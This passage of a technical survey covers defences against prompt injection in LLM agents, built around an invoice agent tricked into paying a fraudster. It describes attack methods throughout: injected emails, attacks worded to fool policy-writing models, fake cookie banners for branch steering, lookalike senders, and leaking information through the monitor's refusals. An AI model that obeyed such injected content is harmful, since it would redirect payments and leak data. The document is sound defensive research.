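The condition holds at the start because the agent isn't yet tainted. The agent can become tainted only by reading something untrusted, and the monitor enters deny mode at that same read. Both states last until a fresh session clears the context. The monitor is therefore in deny mode whenever an injected call arrives, so it refuses the call and nothing changes. The reference agent waits during that step, and every other step is the same for both agents, so the real agent's permitted calls match those of some run of the reference agent.

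That theorem concerns leaks, whereas the diverted €4,200 is a hijacked action. Dongol's paper on relative integrity covers hijacking, as well as monitors that refuse only some uses of a tool. In its banking example, revoking the payment tool also blocked the legitimate bill. Restricting payments to a list of known billers stopped every injected payment to an account off the list and still let the agent pay the bill. However, it did not prevent a second payment to a listed biller, which is why the Northgate routine needs its `has_paid` check.

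The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The theorem does not apply directly to a planner that chooses each call after seeing the last result, as in FIDES.
- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injected program that overwrites one of the plan's variables can leak data without making any call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. A real model might obey only when it sees a certain secret or after a certain refusal, and Dongol leaves that case for future work.
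- A tool call returns only whether the monitor allowed it. This excludes a search engine run by the attacker, who could choose the reply after seeing the query.
- The attacker cannot see refused calls, and a fresh session really does erase everything the model has read, including any stored memory.

The assumption about schedules seems the hardest to defend, because language models routinely react to whatever is in their context. It matters less for the payment routine, whose checks on the account and the amount do not depend on when or why a language model misbehaves. Dongol wrote the proofs with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Isabelle checked every one. The proofs show that the conclusions follow from the formal model, so a firm mainly has to check whether its own agent fits that model.

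### Checking a plan before it runs

A run-time monitor sees one call at a time, but CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL that examines the planner's program in advance, can check rules about a whole run. The firm could require, for example, that no payment happens until somebody has asked for approval:

not (call make_payment) until (request_approval called)

CaMeLoT can also check that something eventually happens, which a monitor cannot enforce by refusing steps. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that requires it to eventually resolve or escalate every incident it opens. They then wrote seven faulty plans, each of which broke a rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL's run-time checks caught only the plan that used an untrusted address. They had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL could not express,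 so the comparison provides little evidence of how often such faults occur.

CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 existing policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend partly or wholly on facts known only when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. On 22 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, run without attacks, both systems allowed a plan that failed to complete the task. They agreed on 59 of the remaining 75, accepting 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeLoT alone accepted nine plans, most of which CaMeL had blocked because of run-time facts, and CaMeL alone accepted seven.

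CaMeLoT can block safe plans because it treats any value of uncertain origin as untrusted. It also ignores the conditions in a program and treats both branches of an "if" as possible, so it can reject a plan over a path that could never run. A more serious limit for the firm is that CaMeLoT treats each tool as a black box. It records that the program called `request_approval` but not what the approver answered. In the plan that Nikolaou and colleagues use as their safe example, the program asks for approval and then isolates a computer from the network without checking the reply. Unless the approval tool stops the program after a refusal, this plan satisfies the rule even when the approver says no, so the firm still needs the run-time check in `pay`.

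CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request, which helps check that a plan serves the user. A language model picks from a fixed set of rule types, and ordinary code translates its choices into logic. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks, but for only 12 of the 16 banking tasks.

### Progent against an attack designed for it

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with the small Qwen2.5-7B model, using the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments and every attacker goal. They left out the travel environment because the model got stuck in very long loops. The same model wrote Progent's policies, whereas Progent's designers had used the larger GPT-4o. They compared runs with no defence, runs with Progent against AgentDojo's standard attack, and runs with Progent against an attack written for it. That attack described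 the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, to get the policy-writing model to add it to the allowed list. The table gives averages over three repetitions.

| Environment | Attack success: no defence | Progent | Progent, adapted attack | Completion under attack: no defence | Progent | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
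| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the mean attack success rate to about a sixth, and the adapted attack did no better than the standard one. Progent reports a similar range, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for its own adapted attacks. But the 2.6% figure may be low partly because the attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentle wording meant for the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not try automated searches for better wording, or attacks that use only tools the policy already allows. An attacker who wants Northgate's money would use only allowed tools, because the agent is supposed to make payments.

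The mean also hides the result most relevant to an invoice agent. In banking, Progent blocked nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. In Slack and the office environment, it completed only about half as many. The sample of eight tasks is too small to tell whether that difference would hold in a larger one. The agent was also of little use in banking to begin with, since it completed under a third of its tasks there.

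### CapLite without its checking component

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested whether small models can write their own security policies. They ran Progent and several other defences with 15 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, testing each model on 929 AgentDojo attacks. Progent's policies let through 676 attacks in total, across 14 of the 15 models. In the two model families they compared by size, the larger models let through more attacks under Progent because those models were also easier to hijack. CaMeL, whose policies people had written in advance, allowed only 20 attacks, although on one model its programs failed to run 68% of the time. These results favour not letting the agent write its own policy, but they don't show how well today's strongest models would write policies.

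Fixed rules derive CapLite's policy from each tool's name, description and list of arguments. The planner receives only the user's request and commits to a list of consequential calls before any tool returns a result. Another step fills the gaps in those calls by choosing from values that ordinary code has extracted. A component called the Mediator then checks every call and allows it only if each argument that decides who or what the call affects, such as a recipient or an amount, exactly equals a value in the user's request.

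No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts. This follows from the design if the code works as described, so the test mainly checks the code. To find out which parts mattered, Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time on eight of the models, with 7,432 attacks in each test:

| Version | Successful attacks | Completion without attack | Completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CapLite | 0 | 25.6% | 26.1% |
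| Without the Mediator | 106 (1.4%) | 31.2% | 29.6% |
| Planner may add calls after reading | 53 (0.7%) | 27.7% | 27.0% |

With no defence, 1,258 (16.9%) of the same attacks succeeded. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the rest of the design, which still commits to its calls in advance when the Mediator is missing. The attacks that succeed without the Mediator are of the Northgate kind, in which a planned call runs with a value from an untrusted source. They succeeded on all eight models. Letting the planner add calls created a different weakness, because an injection could then add an unwanted action as long as that action used only values from the user's request. A firm needs to both commit to the calls in advance and check their values, since neither measure can replace the other.

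Xu and colleagues had a language model independently label the 79 arguments of AgentDojo's consequential tools, and CapLite's rules for classifying arguments were less strict than those labels for 17 of them. Many of these were dates, which CapLite does not require the user to have stated, so an email could still change when a payment goes out.

The clerk's request to "pay the supplier invoices that came in this week" contains no account number or amount. CapLite treats every tool result as untrusted, even one from the firm's own records, so it would have to ask the clerk to confirm each payment. The routine for Northgate avoids those confirmations by comparing values with the firm's records, which is safe only while no outsider can write to those records.

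## How integrity is lost through summaries and extracted values

The payment routine for Northgate can check the billed total against the firm's records, but other tasks give the firm less to check against. An electricity bill has no purchase order to compare it with, and a clerk who wants to know why a supplier is complaining needs the supplier's own account. The planner, the payment routine or the clerk then has to receive something the reader wrote, and whoever wrote the email may have decided what it says. A narrower output gives the attacker fewer options, but one of those may be enough.

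### Summaries

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a dual-model defence in which the planner receives the reader's summary of untrusted content instead of the content itself. Biba's rules would forbid this, because a summary is no more trustworthy than the text it is based on. An attacker could send an email telling the reader to end its summary with the sentence "Company policy requires payment to Northgate's new account". If the reader complies, the attacker's instruction enters the planner's context and no longer looks as if it came from a stranger.

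The reader can also mislead the planner with an accurate summary. A summary of the inbox might include the claims that Northgate has billed €4,200 and has moved to a new bank. The original email contained clues to the fraud, such as a slightly wrong sender address, but a short summary will probably leave them out. The planner then has to judge the claims with less evidence than the reader had. Summarising may well stop some attacks, such as strings of odd characters tuned to one model, but a plain false statement will remain because a good summary keeps the main claims.

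Sometimes the attacker wants the reader to leave something out. Costa and colleagues point out that an email may instruct the reader to produce an empty summary. Northgate might, for example, have emailed its customers a warning about fraudsters. If one reader sees both that email and the attacker's, the attacker's email could make it omit the warning. Giving each email its own reader, as in the map-reduce pattern, prevents one email from hiding another.

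A summary can also mislead the person who reads it, even if the agent never calls a tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a PDF containing an instruction, made to look like a system message, to forward the file to an outside address. The agent repeats the instruction in its summary, and an employee follows it.

Most designs deliberately allow unverified content to reach the user. FIDES treats a reply to the user as inconsequential by default, and SA-CUA lets the agent show the user unverified values. When Costa and colleagues counted successful attacks on AgentDojo, they excluded those that changed only the wording of a text. That is reasonable for a test of tool calls, but a count of zero does not rule out misleading summaries.

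Tallam and Miller would have another model scan each reply for suspicious phrases and links, but the sentence "Northgate has changed banks" contains nothing suspicious. If each reader sees only one email, glue code can simply print the sender's address next to each summary, which at least restores one of the clues.

### Typed values

A designer can keep the reader from passing on sentences by making it return a value of a fixed type, such as a date or an amount. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a computer-use agent, sends each question to a fresh model call that receives only the relevant part of the screen. Ordinary code then checks the answer against the declared type. The permitted types include strings, which can hold any text, so a type protects the planner only if it is narrow. Secure-CUA therefore withholds the answers from the models that operate the screen. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web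 Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes an extension in which the agent may receive a string only after the user approves it. SA-CUA accepts only types from a closed list that excludes free text.

Restricting the reader's output to a narrow type keeps out the attacker's instructions, but the attacker can still substitute a false value that fits the type, such as a different account number. The attacker doesn't need to hijack the reader to do this, because a reader that is working correctly will report whatever number an email gives.

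Seip and colleagues wrote 78 test tasks around this kind of substitution. In some, a forum post recommends a malicious copy of a software project, and fake replies vouch for it. In others, an email comes from an address that resembles a colleague's, or a message gives the wrong username for a teammate. The false value always has the same type as the true one. Seip and colleagues also tried ten hard attacks of various kinds on recent Claude models with their normal safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both of them emails from lookalike senders, and sent those senders a sales report meant for a colleague. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but both successful attacks relied on a false identity, which fits the argument.

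A type can at least limit the damage from a forged amount. If the firm pays electricity bills automatically and the type allows nothing above €500, a forged total costs the firm at most €500 per payment. No similar limit works for account numbers, because every account except the right one is completely wrong.

A hijacked reader can also exploit the question that accompanies the email. In Dongol's model, the attacker chooses the hijacked reader's answer, which can depend on everything the reader receives with the question. Suppose the glue code asks, "We expect a bill for €4,200. What total does this email give?" A hijacked reader can answer €4,200 whatever the email contains, and the payment routine's comparison with the order will succeed. The comparison is a stronger check if the reader never sees the expected total.

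### Counting bits

Information theory gives a way to rank the types. If a type allows N different values, one answer carries at most

log₂N bits,

because an attacker who fully controls the reader can pick any one of N answers and no others. FIDES orders its types by this capacity. The table does the same for outputs that the invoice agent might use.

| Reader's output | Possible values (N) | Bits (log₂N) | What the attacker can still do |
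|---|---|---|---|
| Free text of 200 characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 | Give orders, make false claims or leave things out |
| German account number | 10¹⁸ | 59.8 | Redirect a payment |
| Amount under €10,000, in cents | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | Raise or lower an unchecked bill |
| Date in the next 90 days | 90 | 6.5 | Bring a payment forward or delay it |
| "Invoice", "query" or "other" | 3 | 1.6 | Misfile a message |
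| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | Choose between "pay" and "hold" |

A German IBAN has the letters DE, two check digits and 18 digits for the bank and the account. The check digits are computed from the rest, so the attacker can choose at most 18 digits. Banks use only some of the possible numbers, so an attacker can encode less than 60 bits of information in a valid one.

Sixty bits can encode about nine characters of text, far too few for a persuasive instruction. They can also encode an account number, and an attacker needs only one of the 10¹⁸ possible values, the number of an account they control, to steal every payment the firm makes to Northgate. Capacity therefore measures how many values the attacker can choose from, but not how much harm the worst one can do.

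Capacities also add up. Two answers with N₁ and N₂ possible values have N₁ × N₂ combinations, or log₂N₁ + log₂N₂ bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes if the planner's behaviour depends on every answer. Sixty are enough to specify any German account number, for example if a badly designed planner asked for it piece by piece.

FIDES does not keep this count. Under Costa and colleagues' rule for combining labels, twenty yes-or-no answers together still have the type "yes or no". A policy that accepts one such answer as harmless will therefore accept all twenty, so a firm that relies on the rule should add a counter. To address a similar problem, SA-CUA doesn't apply its exception for short values when several appear in the same row or column and could together form a sentence.

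### Can one bit steer a planner?

Costa and colleagues disagree with Seip and colleagues about the last row of the table. Costa and colleagues consider a user who asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The reader returns a yes or no, which determines the planner's next step. Strictly, this puts untrusted data into the planner's context. Costa and colleagues think a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, and would let the agent create the event. Seip and colleagues reply that one bit can be enough to make the planner take a branch that suits the attacker. Neither group tested its claim directly.

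Each is right about something different. A single bit can't tell the planner about a new account or a new action, so the attacker can't use it to add anything. It can select between things that the planner was already prepared to do, and that is harmful if one of them is dangerous. Let V be the set of permitted answers, and let a(v) be what the agent does after answer v. The most that an attacker can cost the firm is

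max loss(a(v)) over all v in V.

Capacity depends only on the size of V, while the loss depends on what the agent does with each answer.

If the planner asks whether Northgate's bill has arrived, a false answer only makes the firm pay early or late, although an attacker who can hold up every payment could damage the firm's relations with its suppliers. But if the firm pays in advance for urgent orders and the planner asks whether the supplier calls the order urgent, a dishonest supplier who never intends to deliver needs only a one-bit answer, "yes", to collect the full price of the order.

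The FIDES rule is sound if the user would accept what the agent does after every permitted answer, even when the answer is false. Seip and colleagues are right whenever the user would want an action only if the answer is true. The calendar example passes this test as long as an unwanted event does no harm. Costa and colleagues suggest that the reader could also choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. That answer carries 1.6 bits, and one of its three values makes the agent forward the user's email. This choice is safe only if a policy also controls which email the agent forwards and to whom.

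The agent's design affects how easily the firm can apply this test. CaMeL's planner writes both branches before the agent reads anything, so a reviewer or a program can inspect them. FIDES's planner chooses its next step only after it receives the answer, so nobody can list in advance the calls it might make. The firm has to assume a yes could lead to any call the policy allows.

One of Costa and colleagues' test runs shows how little information a planner may need to act. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the text of a transaction because an attacker could have written it, but showed the planner the amounts and dates. The planner judged one large amount suspicious and changed the password without looking at the text. The labels allowed this because Costa and colleagues had treated a field as untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's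 attacks used it. In a real bank account, whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider might be able to trigger the same change with a transfer.

### Branch steering

This problem is much worse for computer-use agents because their plans need so many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The adapted version, CaMeL-NOVA, writes a complete plan before it sees the screen, so the plan has to allow for whatever might be there. The reader describes the screen, a second model call checks the description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the yes-or-no answer selects the next branch. CaMeL-NOVA's plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

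The attacker can't add a branch to the plan but can show the reader content that makes the agent take the wrong one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan contained a routine for finding and dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. Because almost every web task includes that routine, the attacker didn't need to know much about the user's request. To steer a plan for a money transfer, an attacker would have to predict more of the plan and deceive the reader several times in a row.

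Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that check the reader's answer. The first compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It caught some fake banners because their code contained the label "Advertisement", but it failed with a newer kind of advertisement whose code the attacker could make look like a cookie banner's. The second used a different model to check the answer, but that model could not reliably tell fake banners from real ones without also rejecting legitimate pages. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels made it accept fake banners even when it was very strict. Foerster and colleagues had switched off the data policies of CaMeL and FIDES, which are hard to apply to a click, so the results are for separation alone.

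In a larger follow-up study, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) ran the same 74 attacks against CaMeL-NOVA and an ordinary agent. The attacks succeeded in 65 cases against CaMeL-NOVA and in 67 against the ordinary agent, so separation made almost no difference. The result doesn't show that separation is useless, because the benchmark concentrates on attacks that stay within the plan. Not all of the attacks are branch steering. Some change a value or a destination without changing the branch, and a few were meant to add an action from outside the plan. CaMeL-NOVA should make such additions impossible, yet most of those few attacks succeeded too. Zingrillo and colleagues don't explain why.

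Before the agent reads anything, their defence, COBRA, sets limits on which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. Ordinary code checks every outgoing request against these limits. None of the benchmark's 199 attacks on COBRA succeeded, but 174 did when Zingrillo and colleagues disabled the protection each attack targeted. The same team wrote the attacks and the defence, so the zero success rate mainly confirms that the parts work as intended.

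COBRA tries to limit the harm from the worst answer the reader could give, but it does not check whether a branch condition is true. If the attacker convinces the reader that Northgate's bill has arrived, the agent enters the "pay" branch, but that branch can send only the agreed amount to Northgate's usual account. COBRA doesn't count operations, so it could allow a second payment to Northgate. If the user's permission depends on a condition that only untrusted content can settle, the planner should ask the user before committing to the plan.

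The limits also have to be precise. On WASP, an older benchmark of attacks on web agents, rules that named only the permitted sites let through all 14 attacks that stayed on the same site. Rules that also named the permitted operations stopped them. Two other attacks changed only the meaning of a comment that the agent was allowed to post, and no rule about requests could catch those. COBRA's planner writes the limits, and it got them right in 28 of 30 cases that Zingrillo and colleagues checked by hand. In one of the other two, the limits would have allowed an unauthorised operation.

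### Branches, loops and errors

Branches create implicit flows, which are hard to track because nothing visibly moves from one place to another. CaMeL does follow conditions, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Their example leaks a secret, and a similar program could hide an email's influence on a payment:

```
pay_now = True
wait = True
if email_says_urgent: wait = False
if wait: pay_now = False
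if pay_now: make_payment(order)
```

If the email says that the order is urgent, the third line changes `wait`, and the interpreter marks `wait` as untrusted. The fourth line then does nothing, so `pay_now` keeps its original value and its trusted tag, even though the payment goes out because of the email. If the email doesn't mention urgency, the fourth line runs and nobody gets paid. The interpreter adds tags only when a line runs, so it misses the email's effect on `pay_now`, which comes from preventing the fourth line from running.

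The attacker can't write such a program, because the planner finishes it before the agent opens the inbox. The planner could write one by accident, for example from a rule that a payment is approved unless somebody objects. That would do little harm in the invoice agent's case, because its policy already allows an email to decide whether a planned payment happens. The gap would matter to a firm that forbids this for large payments and relies on the tags to enforce the ban.

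Garby and colleagues found a second gap outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs its programs inside an ordinary retry loop that carries no tags. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit. Most systems tolerate a one-bit leak, but repeated retries can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. The loop also threatens integrity, because an email can make the first program fail, after which the planner writes a different one. The attacker doesn't control what the new program contains but can keep making programs fail until the planner writes one that suits the attacker better.

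Tallam and Miller add loop counts, errors and timing to the list. They argue from examples, without experiments, and are mainly concerned with secrets. A program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to anyone who counts the visits. Loops and errors can also damage the invoice agent's work:

- If the program loops over emails and pays one bill for each, an attacker who sends 50 bills gets 50 attempts. The program for Northgate loops over the firm's own unpaid orders, so extra emails don't add payments.
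- If one unreadable attachment raises an error that stops the program, every supplier later in the list goes unpaid. The glue code should record the failure and continue with the next order.

Tallam and Miller would replace such errors with an ordinary result indicating whether the step worked. *SPA* (2026) similarly tells its reader to return an explicit failure value when the answer format includes one. This keeps the program running, but it gives the attacker one more answer to choose. A yes-or-no question that can also fail has three outcomes and carries up to 1.6 bits, so the designer also has to consider what the agent does after a failure.

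### What a refusal gives away

The monitor's refusals also reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an injection that instructs an agent to read a protected password file and then email the attacker. The monitor blocks the read and returns "permission denied" rather than "file not found". The agent can infer that the file exists and include this in the email. Ordinary taint tracking does not flag the message because the agent never read any protected data.

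An attacker can learn more by repeating the trick. Suppose the firm requires a second approval for bills above some limit, and its agent automatically tells suppliers when a bill is waiting for one. An attacker could find any limit up to €10,000, to the nearest euro, with 14 bills by halving the range each time.

Chinaei's defence, ARM, keeps a provenance graph that records each tool call with its inputs and outputs. Unlike most such graphs, it also includes the calls that ARM refused. ARM links each refusal to the next tool call and blocks that call because the refusal may have influenced it. ARM stopped all three attacks that Chinaei built by hand, while a simpler history check stopped none. Only one of the attacks involved a refusal, and no language model took part, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how it would perform in daily use.

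The rule is crude because nobody can see whether a refusal influenced the model. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block a harmless call and miss an attacker who waits before using the information. For the invoice agent, blocking harmless calls may be the more serious error. If the payment routine refuses one forged bill, ARM would block the next supplier's legitimate payment. Taken literally, the published algorithm would count that block as a new refusal and block the following call too, so one forged bill could stop the whole day's payments.

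Refusals can also steer a planner that decides after each result, as in FIDES. The planner receives the refusal and tries another way to finish the task. If the policy refused the call because the total in an email didn't match the order, the sender of the email controlled one bit of the planner's input, even if the refusal message contains none of the email's text. The firm can avoid this by sending refused payments to the clerk and giving the planner the same reply, "submitted", whether or not the payment went through.

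## Ways to raise an untrusted value to trusted

The payment routine takes Northgate's account from the firm's records and ignores any account number in an email. That stops the attacker, but suppliers change banks, and a firm that never updated its records would send payments to closed accounts. The firm needs a way to turn an untrusted account number into a trusted one, a step called endorsement. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Endorsement changes only the value's label, so the firm needs evidence that the new label is right.

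Other operations look similar but don't supply that evidence. A false account number can pass a format check, and a notice that only states the number contains no attack for a detector to find. Declassification changes the confidentiality label. It lets more people read a secret, as when the firm publishes the price it pays Northgate, but doesn't affect whether the information is true.

### Keeping the attacker out of the check

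The theory began with secrets. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a condition for systems that release some secrets on purpose. Five years later, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, extended it to programs. An attacker who interferes with a robust program learns no more than one who merely watches it. Their simplest example is:

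```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change `x` decides whether the program releases a secret, and one who can change `z` decides which secret it releases. The program is robust only if the attacker can change neither.

Seip and colleagues apply the same principle to endorsement in agents. The untrusted value may determine whether it passes the check, but must not influence what the check expects or how it works. Let v be the account number in the email and T the firm's trusted data. The code first computes a set of acceptable values E(T) without looking at v, and then endorses v only if

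v ∈ E(T).

The attacker can choose any v, but can't add anything to E(T). If E(T) contains only Northgate's real account, the worst the attacker can do is make the check fail.

The attacker must not control whether the check runs, either. Myers and colleagues reject any program that endorses a value inside a branch that untrusted data controls. The firm would break this rule if it normally telephoned suppliers about new accounts but accepted the number without a call when the email was marked urgent. It should telephone the supplier about every new account, whatever the email contains.

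A robust check can still be useless if E(T) is too large. A format check is robust in this sense, because nothing in the email changes what counts as a well-formed account number, but its E(T) includes the attacker's account. The `endorse` operation that Myers and colleagues define doesn't check the value. Their analysis allows the endorsed value to be anything, and a programmer who writes `endorse` declares that the security policy doesn't depend on which value it is. In their example, a customer picks one of two pieces of information to buy, and the seller is happy to release either. The firm does care which bank account is used, so it has to narrow E(T) until it would accept every value in the set.

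### Answers built from someone else's secret

Cecchetti and colleagues found that endorsing a value can also be dangerous when it depends on information the untrusted party could not read. They describe a sealed-bid auction in which Bob's bid is computed as Alice's bid plus one. Bob never sees Alice's bid, but once the auctioneer endorses his, he wins by the smallest possible margin.

An agent that compares suppliers' quotes could make the same mistake. Suppose one reader sees Northgate's quote of €14 a box and a rival's emailed quote. The email includes an instruction to report the rival's price as one cent below the lowest other quote. The reader returns €13.99, so the rival undercuts Northgate without learning its price.

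Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse a value only if the people who supplied it could have read it. In simplified form, let W(v) be the outsiders who could have influenced v, and R(v) the outsiders with permission to read everything that went into it. The program may endorse v only if

W(v) ⊆ R(v).

The €13.99 fails the condition because the rival influenced it without having permission to read Northgate's quote. If each quote has its own reader, the rival's price passes because it depends only on the rival's own email. Under the same condition, the glue code shouldn't give the reader the total it expects on a bill, since the attacker had no permission to see that figure. An agent that tracks sources and permitted readers, as CaMeL does, already has most of the information needed to apply the condition.

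Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning without decrypting it. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that every program their type system accepts satisfies nonmalleable information flow. Researchers still disagree about how to define these conditions. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) argues that the original definition of robustness, which compares each attacker with a passive version of the same attacker, was elegant but has not generalised well to programming languages or to nonmalleable flow.

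None of this stops the Northgate fraud by itself. The attacker knows their own account number, so W(v) ⊆ R(v) holds and transparent endorsement permits the firm to endorse the number. The theory rules out some bad ways of running a check, but the firm must still find evidence of whose account it is.

### Format filters and second opinions

In 2006, Umesh Shankar, Trent Jaeger and Reiner Sailer proposed CW-Lite, a lighter version of Clark and Wilson's rules for ordinary operating systems. It requires a filter only where a trusted program actually receives low-integrity data, and the filter must either upgrade or discard each input. This makes the rules much easier to apply to existing software, but the protection depends on how the programmer writes the filter. For example, a filter that checks only the format would accept the new account in the attacker's email.

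The firm might instead ask a second model whether the notice looks genuine. Seip and colleagues reject this method because the model has to read the value it is judging. Their example is a software package whose name includes a claim to be the right package, followed by an instruction for the model to send it data. In the notation above, E would depend on v as well as T, and the attacker could search for a v that persuades the model. Although an account number is too short to hold a persuasive message, the email around it could hold one.

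Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested how well a model can judge stored notes. The model scored each note from 0 to 100 for how malicious it seemed, and the agent refused to act on notes above a threshold. Louck tried a range of thresholds on 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions. The strictest threshold stopped every attack but also every legitimate action. The strictest one that allowed all the legitimate actions let through 25.9% of the attacks, and a stricter one that let through 3.7% of the attacks allowed only a third of the legitimate actions.

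Louck's explanation is that malicious and honest notes both read as harmless. The test was small, used only three models, and came from the designer of a competing defence, so a better judge might well do better. It still couldn't recognise a false account number just by reading the email. In a larger test, Louck's attacker added phrases such as "[Bank-confirmed]" to the planted text. Such attacks succeeded 22.2% of the time with no defence and 12.9% with a judge.

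### Asking the user

Many agents leave the decision to a person. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's GPTs, which asked for confirmation before every tool call. They argue that constant requests tire users, who then approve harmful actions without thinking or stop using the agent. Seip and colleagues give the same warning, citing earlier work on security fatigue. The argument is plausible, but neither team measured how often people approve harmful requests.

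A rough calculation shows why it might be large. If an agent asks a clerk for 50 approvals a week and one request a year is fraudulent, the clerk sees about 2,600 requests for each one they should refuse.

RTBAS is designed to ask the user less often. Before the agent's model chooses a tool call, a screener selects the parts of the conversation relevant to that choice. Code combines the labels of those parts and masks anything in the conversation whose label is more restrictive than the combined label. The model then proposes a call based on the unmasked parts, and RTBAS asks the user only if the combined label violates the policy for that tool.

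The screener can be another language model, or a small network that estimates relevance from attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. If the screener overlooks an untrusted email, the code masks it, so the untrusted text does not get through unnoticed. Wrongly including an email leads to an unnecessary question for the user, so an attacker who can influence the screener might add to the user's fatigue.

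Zhong and colleagues counted unnecessary questions on 37 tasks they wrote about shopping, payments and flights. An agent that always asked did so needlessly in 11 tasks, compared with 3 for RTBAS with the language-model screener and 6 with the attention-based one. Each version of RTBAS also failed to ask in 4 tasks where it should have. These tasks tested for leaks of private data, not prompt injection. In their injection tests on AgentDojo, RTBAS skipped any call that broke the policy, so the results don't show what users would have decided. If the same reduction in unnecessary questions applied to the clerk above, about 700 legitimate requests would remain for every fraudulent one.

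RTBAS would still require confirmation of Northgate's new account, since the payment depends on the email. A clerk who sees only "Pay €4,200 to Northgate's new account?" has no more evidence than the model had, so the clerk's approval is only another second opinion. Confirmation works as endorsement when the clerk consults something the attacker didn't write. The request could show the old account beside the new one, label the new one as coming from an email, and include the telephone number already on file.

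### Working out the answer without seeing the candidate

SA-CUA, the screen-operating agent by Seip and colleagues, tries to endorse values without asking anyone. Applied to Northgate's new account, the method would work as follows:

1. The reader extracts the account number, and code stores it as a hidden variable.
2. A component that never sees this candidate works out what the answer should be, using only trusted sources. The expectation can be one value, a short list or a pattern.
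3. Code puts the candidate and the expected value into the same format, for example by removing spaces, and tests whether they match. No model takes part in this comparison.
4. If they match, the code labels the candidate trusted and shows it to the planner. Otherwise it stays hidden, and the planner can't use it in a consequential action.

In one test, the user asked the agent to copy the address of a software project from a forum thread. An attacker had posted an address with the owner's name misspelled as "tpepe" instead of "tpope". The planner's model, asked for the project's address without seeing the thread, gave a different address from memory, so the check failed. The agent then confirmed the model's answer through GitHub's search service and downloaded the real project.

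SA-CUA has several sources for the expectation in step 2. The table shows how some of them would apply to a bank account, a case that Seip and colleagues did not test in this way.

| Source of the expectation | How SA-CUA uses it | Northgate's new account |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The value must appear in it as a complete term | Works only if the clerk typed the number |
| The model's own knowledge | A model answers from memory, without seeing the screen | Fails, since the model can't know a new private account |
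| A list by the planner | The page can only choose among values the planner wrote | Works only if the firm's records contain the new number |
| A controlled registry | Code looks for an exact match in an index that outsiders can't edit | Needs a trusted register of suppliers' accounts |
| An approved website | Another reader finds the answer there without knowing the candidate | Works if Northgate publishes its account on such a site |
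| The right form | Code checks only the pattern | Accepts the attacker's account |

The last source is a format filter, which SA-CUA uses for values that the task deliberately leaves open, such as a version number. The list also needs care. In one task, the planner could supply five software packages and let the page's content determine the choice. This is safe only if the user would be content with any of the five.

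A value's presence in a registry is weak evidence that it can be trusted if anyone can add entries. SA-CUA therefore endorses a package name if it appears in the Ubuntu archive, where only trusted maintainers can add names, but not if it appears only in PyPI, a public index of Python packages that is open to anyone. A fraudster can likewise open a bank account, so proof that the account exists is little reason to trust it.

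SA-CUA also limits how far an attacker can influence which evidence it consults. The question it sends to an approved website must come from trusted text, and the address of an official list must contain a term from the user's request. Without these limits, an attacker could make a claim in a forum post and recommend a page they had prepared to confirm it. The sources remain a weak point. For example, Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as an authority even though outsiders write much of its content. They do this because some tasks would otherwise be impossible.

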